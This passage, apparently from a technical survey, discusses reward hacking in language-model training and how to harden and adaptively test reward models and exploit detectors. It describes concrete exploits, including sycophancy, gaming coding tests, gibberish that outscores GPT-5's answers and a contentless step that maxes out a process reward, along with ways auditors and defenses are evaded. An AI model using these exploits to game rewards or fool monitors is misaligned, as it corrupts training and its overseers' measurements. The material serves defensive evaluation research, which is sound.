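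The researchers then freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on the gated reward $r \cdot A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. In one test on responses that the reward model scored highly, good responses averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the score barely distinguished them. The auditor's probabilities averaged 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a good response with these average values would earn about 0.72, and an exploit about 0.04.

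The complete defense was therefore tested against an optimizer, and it worked well against sycophancy. After training on the gated reward, Llama 3.1 8B was sycophantic 36.4% of the time, only about two percentage points more than before reinforcement learning. The defense worked less well against gaming of coding tests. The gaming rate was far lower than under the ordinary reward but still almost five times the starting rate.

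The paper doesn't report a test with a new attacker trained from scratch against the finished auditor. The researchers argue that an ordinary policy puts less pressure on the auditor than the attacker did, and one of their experiments supports this. When they trained the attacker on the gated reward, which is the objective an ordinary policy has, 44% of its outputs were confirmed exploits, compared with 71% under the evasion objective. But 44% is still high, and the gated reward also encourages evasion. With $\gamma = 2$, a response that doubles its probability from 0.21 to 0.42 gets four times the reward. At the chosen settings, the auditor missed between 5.2% and 8.6% of exploits, depending on the task, and policy training would reinforce the ones it missed.

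Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, describe another detector based on internal activations, which they use after a policy has finished training. They first fit a new reward function that explains how the policy's responses differ from the reference policy's, then look for features in it that contribute unusually strongly to known exploits. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random ordinary response, was between 0.86 and 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for a threshold on the reward. These figures measure how well the detector works on a policy that was never trained against it. That may be enough for auditing a finished policy, but a detector whose output becomes part of a reward needs the same scrutiny as the auditor.

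### Ensembles and penalties for disagreement

Combining several weak defenses does not necessarily produce a strong one, even though an attacker has to get past all of them at once. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks that broke all three combinations tested. One of these, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on an image, on a copy with fewer colors and on a blurred copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on attacks that ignored the defense, but the paper's attack fooled it on every image tried. On CIFAR-10, fooling the whole system took smaller changes than fooling the color-reduction step alone.

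They also combined three unrelated detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Their attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class and searched for an image that the system would put in a different wrong class. The average Euclidean size of the changes it needed rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small to see. The detectors added so little because they shared weaknesses. Adversarial examples built to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third more than 90% of the time.

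Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces only the errors that the models don't share. If those errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, averaging five models reduces it to about 0.45. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for the models' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

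Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two more cautious ways to combine scores. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score in the ensemble. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean of the $k$ models' scores $r_i$ and subtracts a multiple of their variance:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i(x,y) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

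Suppose one of five reward models scores an exploit at 4 and the others score it at 1, while all five score a good response at 1.2. The exploit's mean is 1.6, so averaging ranks it above the good response. Its lowest score is 1, and its uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.88, so both cautious rules rank it below the good response. But if all five models score the exploit at 4, the variance is zero and all three rules rank the exploit higher.

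Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, using labels from a much larger gold reward model. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They first used each ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, although averaging did when the labels were noisy. They then trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality.

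This setup favored ensembles because the gold reward had also produced the labels. The label flips were random, so they introduced no systematic bias for all five models to learn. Human preference data contain such biases, including a preference for longer responses.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found less benefit with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed much more on responses from a policy trained to maximize the reward from one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

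Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. On a summarization task, responses chosen by a single large reward model beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five. In some reinforcement learning runs, quality still fell while the reward score rose, but this happened least often with ensembles from five pretraining runs.

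Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that no ensemble prevented, because every member rewarded them. When they trained policies to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, perhaps because making fewer claims leaves fewer chances to be wrong. The researchers suggest that far from the training data, all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. If so, a penalty for disagreement among the models is smallest on the exploits that matter most.

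Both studies trained policies on the ensemble's combined score, so they tested the complete defense against an optimizer, though not one designed to defeat it. The results support using ensembles against errors specific to one reward model, ideally with members from different pretraining runs. But few developers can afford several pretraining runs, and models from different companies may still share biases if they learn from similar preference data.

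### Restricting internal values

Other defenses tried to make a classifier more stable by constraining its internal values or its gradients. One trained the network to keep the hidden values for different classes in separate regions. RobustBench lists this defense and several similar ones near the bottom of its CIFAR-10 table:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16% | 0.28% |
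| Jacobian regularization | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Manifold regularization | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| ClusTR (clustering) | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The standard attacks in AutoAttack, without any tailoring, reduced these defenses' robust accuracy almost to that of an undefended network. A tidier hidden space does not by itself stop an attacker from moving an image out of the correct region.

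The nearest equivalent for reward models comes from *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which attributes overoptimization mainly to excessive variation in the norm, or length, of the hidden state. When a score is $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a weight vector and $h$ is the hidden state, it equals the norm of $w$ times the norm of $h$ times the cosine of the angle between them. A response with an unusually long hidden state can therefore get an extreme score even if the hidden state's direction is unremarkable.

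Their remedy penalizes the reward model when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero, rather than constraining the norms directly. Scores of 3, −3, 2 and −2 incur no penalty. If the first score is 30 instead, the sum is 27, and training pushes the sum back toward zero. The benefit has to come from discouraging extreme scores, not from centering them, because adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. The penalty discourages extreme scores only for responses in the training data, and only experiments can show whether the effect extends to a policy's new responses.

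Hong and colleagues trained policies against their reward models, which is better evidence than a score on fixed examples. The policies agreed more closely with the gold reward than those trained against ordinary reward models. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, responses were 40% shorter and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7% higher, which suggests that the policy was exploiting length less.

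Other results are less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their preference reward models with a small penalty that pulled the sum of each pair's scores toward zero, to make scores comparable across an ensemble. Policies still learned to exploit those models. *BaseReward* (2025), which develops a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty at several strengths and left it out of the default training. Neither result directly tests Hong and colleagues' method, whose penalty applies to whole batches. Hong and colleagues also report results only for ordinary policy training, so it is unclear how their method would fare against an attacker that searches specifically for responses with long hidden states.

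### Hidden gradients

Defensive distillation was an early case of a wider problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine learning conference whose developers claimed robustness even against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing those examples. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defenses, whose claims held up, both used adversarial training.

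The gradients became useless in three ways. Some defenses included a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran the real step when computing the output and substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defenses changed the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice was misleading for the next. Averaging gradients over many random choices fixed this. The remaining defenses passed the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded, and the researchers got around the chain with an approximation or a change of variables. The effect on robust accuracy was large:

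| Defense | Developers' attack | Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into a row of 0s and 1s) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which reached 47% accuracy under attack. The encoding partly blocked the weak attack used in training, so the network learned little about resisting a strong one.

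The comparison with reward models fails here because a policy learns only from scores, so hiding the reward model's gradients doesn't stop the policy from exploiting it. A policy can train on a score that involves rounding, or on a verdict from another language model. Random changes to the score don't stop it either, because training averages over many responses.

Hidden gradients can still mislead a developer. If gradient-guided token swaps rarely fool a reward model, the model may be robust, or its gradients may be uninformative, in which case a policy could exploit it as easily as before. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, and two of them apply directly. One is that an attack that ignores gradients does better than one that uses them, and the other is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. RobustBench has a possible case, a defense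 that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack. Repeating two of the attacks, mostly one that makes random changes and looks only at the output, reduced it to 7.40%.

### Flat scores

For a policy, the equivalent of a missing gradient is a set of scores that hardly differ. Suppose a developer compresses the top of the reward scale so that every plausible response scores close to 10, in the hope that an exploit will have little to gain. The policy writes four responses to a prompt, and they score 9.98, 9.99, 10.00 and 9.99. GRPO subtracts the mean, 9.99, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.0071:

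$$\frac{9.98-9.99}{0.0071} \approx -1.41, \qquad 0, \qquad \frac{10.00-9.99}{0.0071} \approx 1.41, \qquad 0$$

The normalization undoes the flattening, so scores of 2, 6, 10 and 6 would give the same four advantages. If the third response scored higher because of an exploit, training reinforces the exploit as strongly as if it had earned four extra points instead of 0.01.

Normalizing the reward also weakens the KL penalty relative to the original scores. If the algorithm applies the penalty separately from the normalized reward, dividing the reward by 0.0071 has about the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 0.0071, so a coefficient of 0.05 acts like one of 0.00035. By the earlier formula, an exploit that starts at one in a million would need an advantage of only about 0.005 points to take over, instead of 0.69, as long as the spread of scores stayed the same.

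Flat scores can slow a policy if the algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0. Common optimizers such as Adam enlarge small updates, so the steps might not be much smaller, but the KL penalty would easily outweigh the reward. Exact ties stop learning altogether because every advantage is zero, and they can happen by accident. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in AI training, can represent only multiples of 1/16 near 10, so it would round all four scores to 10. Storing the scores with more precision would bring back both the differences and the exploit.

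Flattening also reduces the reward for real improvements, so even where it works, it slows useful learning. To help, a defense must make the reward gained from the exploit small compared with the other reward differences between responses in the same group. If an exploit adds 0.01 and unrelated differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, normalization leaves the exploit with an average advantage of only about 0.2 standard deviations, and the policy needs many more samples to learn it. Compressing the whole reward scale shrinks both numbers and leaves their ratio almost unchanged.

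### When a breakable defense is enough

Athalye and colleagues argue that it isn't meaningful to limit an attacker's computing power. If one defense takes a second to break and another takes ten, they consider the two equally robust. That is reasonable for a deployed classifier, whose attackers can spend as long as they like. In policy training, however, the developer decides how many responses the policy generates, so making exploits ten times slower to find can determine whether the policy turns out good or bad.

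Suppose an exploit appears in one of every 1,000 responses from the reference policy, and a detector misses 5% of those. The policy earns full reward for the exploit about once in 20,000 responses. In a run of 59,000 responses, the average length in the *SimHack* data, this would happen about three times even if the policy never changed. In a run a tenth as long, the chance of this happening at least once is about 26%. The detector could be adequate for the short run but not the long one, although a determined attacker could get past it in either case.

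Before relying on a defense of this kind, a developer should test it by training a policy for longer than the planned run, starting from the same reference policy and using the same algorithm and penalty. The number of training steps alone can be misleading. Coste and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 6,000 for their largest reward models because policies learned more slowly against them. If they had stopped at 3,000, slow learning could have looked like robustness. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by training each policy roughly until its reward stopped improving.

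The test also needs a gold reward that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a language model that wasn't trained on those data. They found more overoptimization with the language model. A developer who had used only the larger reward model would have overestimated how long the policies could safely train.

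A defense that is adequate for one run may not be adequate for repeated use. Each new run gives a policy another chance to find an exploit that the defense misses, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring policy is more likely to choose one that found it. With the detector above, a policy has about a 26% chance of earning full reward for the exploit in a single short run, but the chance that at least one policy does so over twenty such runs is more than 99%.

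## Testing a hardened reward model with adaptive attacks

A reward model that withstands one policy may fail against the next, so showing that it has been hardened requires serious attempts to break it. Researchers took several years to learn how to make such attempts on image classifiers. They wrote rules for evaluating defenses, found that defenses still broke even when their developers had tried to follow the rules, and then automated part of the testing.

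### How researchers repaired classifier evaluation

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises developers to begin with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, no experiment can disprove the claim that a defense works. Testers should then assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and should design attacks specifically for it. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because their designers tuned them on earlier defenses.

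According to the same guidance, random testing can't replace an attack. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials would reveal the fault less than 0.1% of the time, so the system would almost always look like one that never fails. Someone who deliberately searches for the failure has a much better chance of finding it.

The guidance came with a checklist, and a revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) responds to each item. Under the checklist, developers should, among other things, test with attacks not used in training, plot the success rate against the attacker's budget, and confirm that the adaptive attack does better than simpler ones such as random search.

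Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no developers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers picked 13 defenses from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and got past all of them. They used no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried. A common mistake among developers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

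Another mistake in many evaluations was using an inconsistent loss function. The loss is the quantity that an attack tries to maximize, and Tramèr and colleagues call it consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer could reach the highest possible value without fooling the classifier. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defenses, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

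A month later, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automated test that runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if none of them causes an error. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that use different loss functions and adjust their step sizes automatically. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack makes random changes and uses only the classifier's output. The variety helps because some defenses disable one attack but not the others, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images.

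Fixed settings made defenses easy to compare, but a defense can still block these four attacks better than it blocks an attacker who knows about it. RobustBench therefore lists the best known attack result beside the AutoAttack result. Three of its CIFAR-10 entries add a defense to a network that had already gone through adversarial training:

| Added defense | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
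|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse filters out small variations in the network's internal features. It would hold the record for robust accuracy by AutoAttack's figures. But when testers ran AutoAttack's two PGD attacks using a smooth approximation of the filter, robust accuracy fell below that of the network without the filter. The other two entries show the same reversal. For the neural ODE, testers also attacked the original network and tried the resulting images on the defended one. These errors of two to seven points are much smaller than those in earlier evaluations, but large enough to make additions that slightly weakened a network look like improvements.

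Tailored attacks can matter far more than this. The defense that keeps only the largest values in each layer had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues used a tailored attack to reduce the accuracy of a different network with the same defense to 0.16%.

Adaptive attacks also defeated most of the 12 language model defenses that researchers re-tested in 2025. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in adaptive tests, but its protection doesn't carry over to other threat models.

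### Defining success for language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that attacks and defenses are harder to evaluate for language models than for classifiers. The task is easy to define for an image classifier, where the attacker must cause an error by changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. Someone attacking a language model can submit any text, and people disagree about which outputs are harmful. Automated searches also work less well on text, so human experts still find stronger attacks than algorithms do.

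Testers usually ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. These judges are less reliable than people, and attackers can fool them too. A judge may also miss the same attacks as the defense, which can then get a near-perfect score without stopping them. This would be a serious problem for a hardened reward model if the same judge labeled its adversarial training pairs and later counted successful attacks. The reward model may have learned the judge's mistakes, and the test couldn't detect them.

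*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* argues nearly the opposite for models that score text. A reward model fails when a rejected response outscores a chosen one, which anyone can check without defining harm. This argument works well for typos and scrambled tokens, because such edits don't turn a bad response into a good one. It is weaker for fluent edits. Tamber and colleagues note that when a single fluent word swap raised a score, the new word may often have been a reasonable choice. If the attacker writes a whole new response, as a policy does, that response has no existing label, so the tester needs a judge.

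Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may be harder to attack on average than older ones, but think that the worst case has hardly changed. The relevant case for a reward model lies between the two. A policy in training can do much better than an average attack, but it can't reach the worst possible response, so testers need to find out which exploits it can reach.

### What it means when an attack stops working

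Papers on hardening often report that the attack used in training eventually fails. For example, Bukharin and colleagues found that Adv-RM's attack no longer succeeded after two rounds of adversarial training.

Each round used a new attacker trained against the current reward model, so the attack could adjust to whatever the previous round had changed. This makes the result better evidence than a low success rate on old examples. It shows that the hardened reward model has few weaknesses that this attacker can find from this starting policy and with this much training.

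It doesn't show that the reward model has few weaknesses of other kinds, because the search avoids responses that both of Adv-RM's reward models overrate. Even a perfect optimizer would miss these responses, so the attacker's loss is, in Tramèr and colleagues' terms, inconsistent with the aim of finding exploits.

The attack could also stop working while the target still has exploits. If the second reward model has learned from the adversarial pairs too, the two models may agree more often, which would leave the attacker with no signal to follow. This would resemble the classifier defenses that hid their gradients.

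There is some doubt about the measured success rate because DeepSeek-R1 judged which attacks on the hardened reward models had succeeded. In the tests described earlier, it confirmed fewer of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B than human annotators did. If the weaknesses that survive hardening are the kind DeepSeek-R1 tends to miss, the measured success rate will fall further than the true one.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, express the general problem as a pair of bounds. Let $\delta^*$ be the largest error that any permitted attack could cause. Then

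$$\delta_{\text{found}} \le \delta^* \le \delta_{\text{proved}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{found}}$ is the largest error testers have caused, and $\delta_{\text{proved}}$ is a mathematically proven limit on the error. Such proofs have been hard to extend to large image datasets and are even harder to extend to language models. Without a proof, a failed attack lowers $\delta_{\text{found}}$ but leaves $\delta^*$ unknown.

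Schwinn and colleagues also describe two checks for faulty tests of image classifiers. An attack with a larger budget should do better, and an attack with no limits should always succeed, since the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The second check is hard to apply to chatbots, because even unlimited automated attacks often fail on them. It is easier to apply to reward models, because the attacker can train directly on the score.

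### A search for high-scoring gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reports something close to an unlimited attack on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The attackers were trained on 10,000 prompts from real users, with the reward model's score as the only feedback.

As described earlier, a fixed mapping turned each attacker's text into other tokens before scoring. In one version, the attacker was Qwen3 8B, and the researchers looked up its token numbers in Llama's vocabulary, which assigns them to different pieces of text. In the other, the attacker was Llama 3.1 8B, and the mapping shuffled the vocabulary at random. They tested both on 100 new prompts, with eight responses to each:

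| Text | Average score | Share that outscored GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Qwen attacker, Llama's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Llama attacker, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

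The reward model gave random tokens low scores, so it doesn't reward nonsense in general, and the attacker had to find particular kinds that score well. Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18.15, and only nine of 800 responses outscored GPT-5's answers. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. The attacks also worked on a sister model based on Qwen3 8B, where 97.9% and 92.9% of the responses outscored GPT-5's.

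Tamber and colleagues attacked the same Llama-based reward model with their own methods. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 88.0% of the time and fluent word swaps 93.7%, but inserted sentences only 2.0%. The success criteria differed, as described earlier. Even so, a developer who ran only the inserted-sentence test could have reported a 2% attack success rate for a reward model that scores nonsense above GPT-5's answers.

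### Process reward models under increasing pressure

*Reward Under Attack* tells us more about training because its strongest attack is an ordinary policy. The paper tests open process reward models, which score each step of a solution, at three levels of pressure.

The lowest level of testing used edits to solutions, with no optimization. Rewording, padding or shortening a solution changed the average score from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Skywork models by at most 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models differed more when an edit damaged the reasoning. Adding a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork model's by only 0.15.

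The next level of attack used the gradient search described earlier to optimize 100 tokens on flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On problems from 2025, the tokens raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924 for a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 0.320 to 0.377 for the 7B version. The Qwen model's average fell from 0.287 to 0.245, so it was the most robust of the three by this test.

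At the highest level, the paper used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on the 2024 problems. It reports that policies reached rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs differed. With the 1.5B Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero.

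The policy trained against the Qwen reward model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and a sentence with no mathematics in it contains no mistakes to lower the score. The gradient search couldn't have found this exploit because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution, and the flawed step kept the minimum low. The policy could omit that step. Although the search had full access to the reward model, the limit on what it could change made the most easily exploited model look the safest.

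For the Skywork model, the researchers estimated how much of the gain came from style. Solutions to new problems scored an average of 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average dropped to 0.472, erasing 43% of the gain. Yet at the lowest level of pressure, rewording had lowered the 7B Skywork model's scores by only 0.02. The two figures come from models of different sizes, but the contrast suggests that a reward model can seem insensitive to style until a policy starts to optimize for it.

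These runs probably exaggerate how easily exploits take over. The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it could hardly earn more reward without an exploit. In Prime Intellect's experiments, described earlier, real improvement delayed the exploit. There are also only 30 AIME problems a year, which makes it easier for one trick to dominate. The paper reports no KL coefficient. A stronger policy and a larger set of easier problems would make the test fairer.

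### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester runs an attack on 128 prompts, the number Bukharin and colleagues used, and it never succeeds. If the attack would work on a share $p$ of all such prompts, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{128}$. Setting the chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/128} \approx 0.023$$

At 95% confidence, the attack could still work on up to about 2.3% of prompts. When an attack has zero successes in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about $3/n$.

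The same calculation applies if the tester draws 128 responses from an ordinary policy and finds no exploits, so the exploit rate could still be 2.3%. Each step of Tamber and colleagues' policy training used 512 responses, and a run lasted about 640 steps, or about 328,000 responses. At a rate of 2.3%, the policy would receive reward for about 7,500 exploits. A tester would need about 980,000 responses with no exploits to show by sampling alone that a run of this size would contain fewer than one on average. Nobody can check that many by hand, so testers have to search for exploits instead of relying on random samples.

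A small test may also be unable to show that hardening helped. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic setting, an ordinary overoptimized policy met the strict criterion on only 1.34% of test prompts before any hardening. If hardening had no effect, a repeat test on 128 prompts would still have about an 18% chance of finding no successes.

Exploits that the judge misses weaken the result further. If the judge recognizes only a share $s$ of exploits, the upper limit becomes $p/s$. Llama 405B confirmed 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, while human annotators confirmed 83%, which suggests that $s$ was about 0.29 for that kind of exploit. With such a judge, zero successes on 128 prompts would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 8%.

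These figures all assume that trials are independent and that test prompts resemble those in training. Responses to the same prompt often succeed or fail together, so a tester learns more from 128 prompts with one response each than from 16 prompts with eight each.

### Attacks that overstate the danger

Some successful attacks find inputs that a policy with a KL penalty would never reach. The gibberish described earlier is the clearest example. The attacker faced no KL penalty and started its search from nonsense, which an ordinary policy would have to generate on its own.

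A rough calculation shows how strongly a KL penalty would discourage gibberish. The best gibberish scored 26.3 points more than GPT-5's answers on average. With $\beta = 0.05$ on this scale, the penalty cancels that advantage when the divergence reaches $26.3/0.05 = 526$ nats. If the reference policy would write each nonsense token about one time in a thousand, each one adds about 7 nats, and the advantage is gone after 75 tokens. The attacker's responses could run to 2,048 tokens. Repeated tokens would add less, because language models tend to continue a repetition, but the policy would still have to write a lot of nonsense first.

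The reward for producing gibberish may also come very late in a response. When the Qwen attacker's responses were cut to their first 1,792 tokens, they scored only about 7 on average. The score rose above 30 only at full length, so a policy that tried shorter passages of the same gibberish would not have received a high reward to learn from.

Searches that edit one response at a time also overstate the danger, for the reasons given earlier. Adv-RM's attacker has a different advantage over an ordinary policy because it earns reward for making two models disagree.

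But a policy can sometimes learn to produce strange text. Adv-RM's attacker started as an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and had no token mapping, yet it learned to put gibberish in the middle of a long response, which Llama-Nemotron 70B rewards. To judge whether a policy could reach an exploit, a tester can look for it in a large sample of the reference policy's responses. If it never appears, the tester can look for weaker versions that already raise the score, such as a single odd phrase in an otherwise normal answer.

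Unrealistic attacks are still useful for checking that the test works. A search trained on reward scores found gibberish that beat two of the best open reward models, so if a similar search fails on a hardened model, the tester should first suspect a mistake in the search.

### A test procedure

A developer who wants to know whether hardening worked, or an outsider checking the claim, could proceed as follows.

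1. Write down the claim and the criterion for success. The claim should name the reference policy, the training algorithm, the KL coefficient, the prompts and the number of responses in a run. A successful attack might be a response that the reward model scores above the reference policy's average and that people consider clearly worse than a typical response. Fixing this in advance prevents arguments later about whether an odd result counts. It also separates attacks that refute the claim from those that go beyond it. Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction for classifiers: an attack outside the stated threat model can be important, but it doesn't break the defense.

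2. Choose a judge that played no part in the hardening. People should check at least a sample of the responses, including some that the judge considered harmless. Before the test, give the judge a set of known exploits and good but unusual answers, and record how many it gets wrong in each direction.

3. Decide what the attacker knows. The main attacker should learn from scores alone, as a policy does. Another should have the reward model's weights and a full description of the hardening method. Keeping the method secret offers little protection, since a policy needs only the scores. Someone who understands the method should also list reasons why it might fail and build an attack around each. People should write some exploits by hand, because they may think of things that an automated search misses.

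4. Raise the budget until the success rate levels off, and run every attack on the original reward model as well. Otherwise a small budget can exaggerate the benefit of hardening. In Tamber and colleagues' passage-search experiment, described earlier, hardening cut the smaller search's success rate by 87%, from 72.2% to 9.3%, but the larger search's by only 22%, from 99.7% to 78.0%.

5. Include held-out attacks, chosen as described earlier, and count a prompt as safe only if it survives every attack, as AutoAttack does with images. If two attacks each succeed on 10% of prompts, the combined rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

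6. Train a complete policy with the settings named in the claim, from several random seeds, and have the judge compare its responses with the reference policy's. If the policy finds an exploit that every attack missed, the attacks were too weak, and their low success rates no longer count for much. Report exploits that the attacks found and the policy didn't, because another reference policy or a smaller KL coefficient could bring them within reach.

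The last step is the most expensive, so a developer may prefer to run it only after the reward model has passed the others, but it shouldn't replace them. Even if three policy runs find no exploits, the failure rate per run could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, because $0.37^3$ is about 0.05. The earlier attacks can search many more responses for the same money and can show which exploits a fourth run might find.

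## Training a policy against the reward model and updating it

Anyone who defends a deployed classifier has to commit to a model first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. The developer of a reward model can respond to attacks as they appear. If a policy starts to exploit the reward model during training, the developer can stop the run, go back to an earlier copy of the policy, have people label its responses and train a new reward model. The reward model stays fixed during a run, so the policy can adapt to it, but the developer can update it before the next run. Most developers release only the policy, so a remaining weakness in the reward model does no harm unless the policy has learned to exploit it.

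The value of this advantage depends on how much quality a policy loses before anyone notices, and on whether correcting one exploit also prevents similar ones.

### How far a policy can go before quality falls

Measuring overoptimization takes many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they used as the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs, then optimized against them and tracked the gold reward.

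The two optimization methods were reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged, draws $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, or 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold reward from the starting policy's average. Two simple formulas then fit the results:

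$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The fitted numbers $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and $b$ how strongly overoptimization then reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

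The formulas also show how precisely a developer needs to stop. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The share of the peak improvement that a policy keeps depends only on its distance relative to the peak, whatever $a$ and $b$ are:

| KL divergence compared with the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
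| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Under reinforcement learning, stopping at half the ideal divergence loses about 5% of the improvement, and stopping at double loses about 8%. The whole improvement disappears at about 7.4 times the ideal divergence. Developers therefore benefit greatly from being able to stop, but they don't have to find the exact peak.

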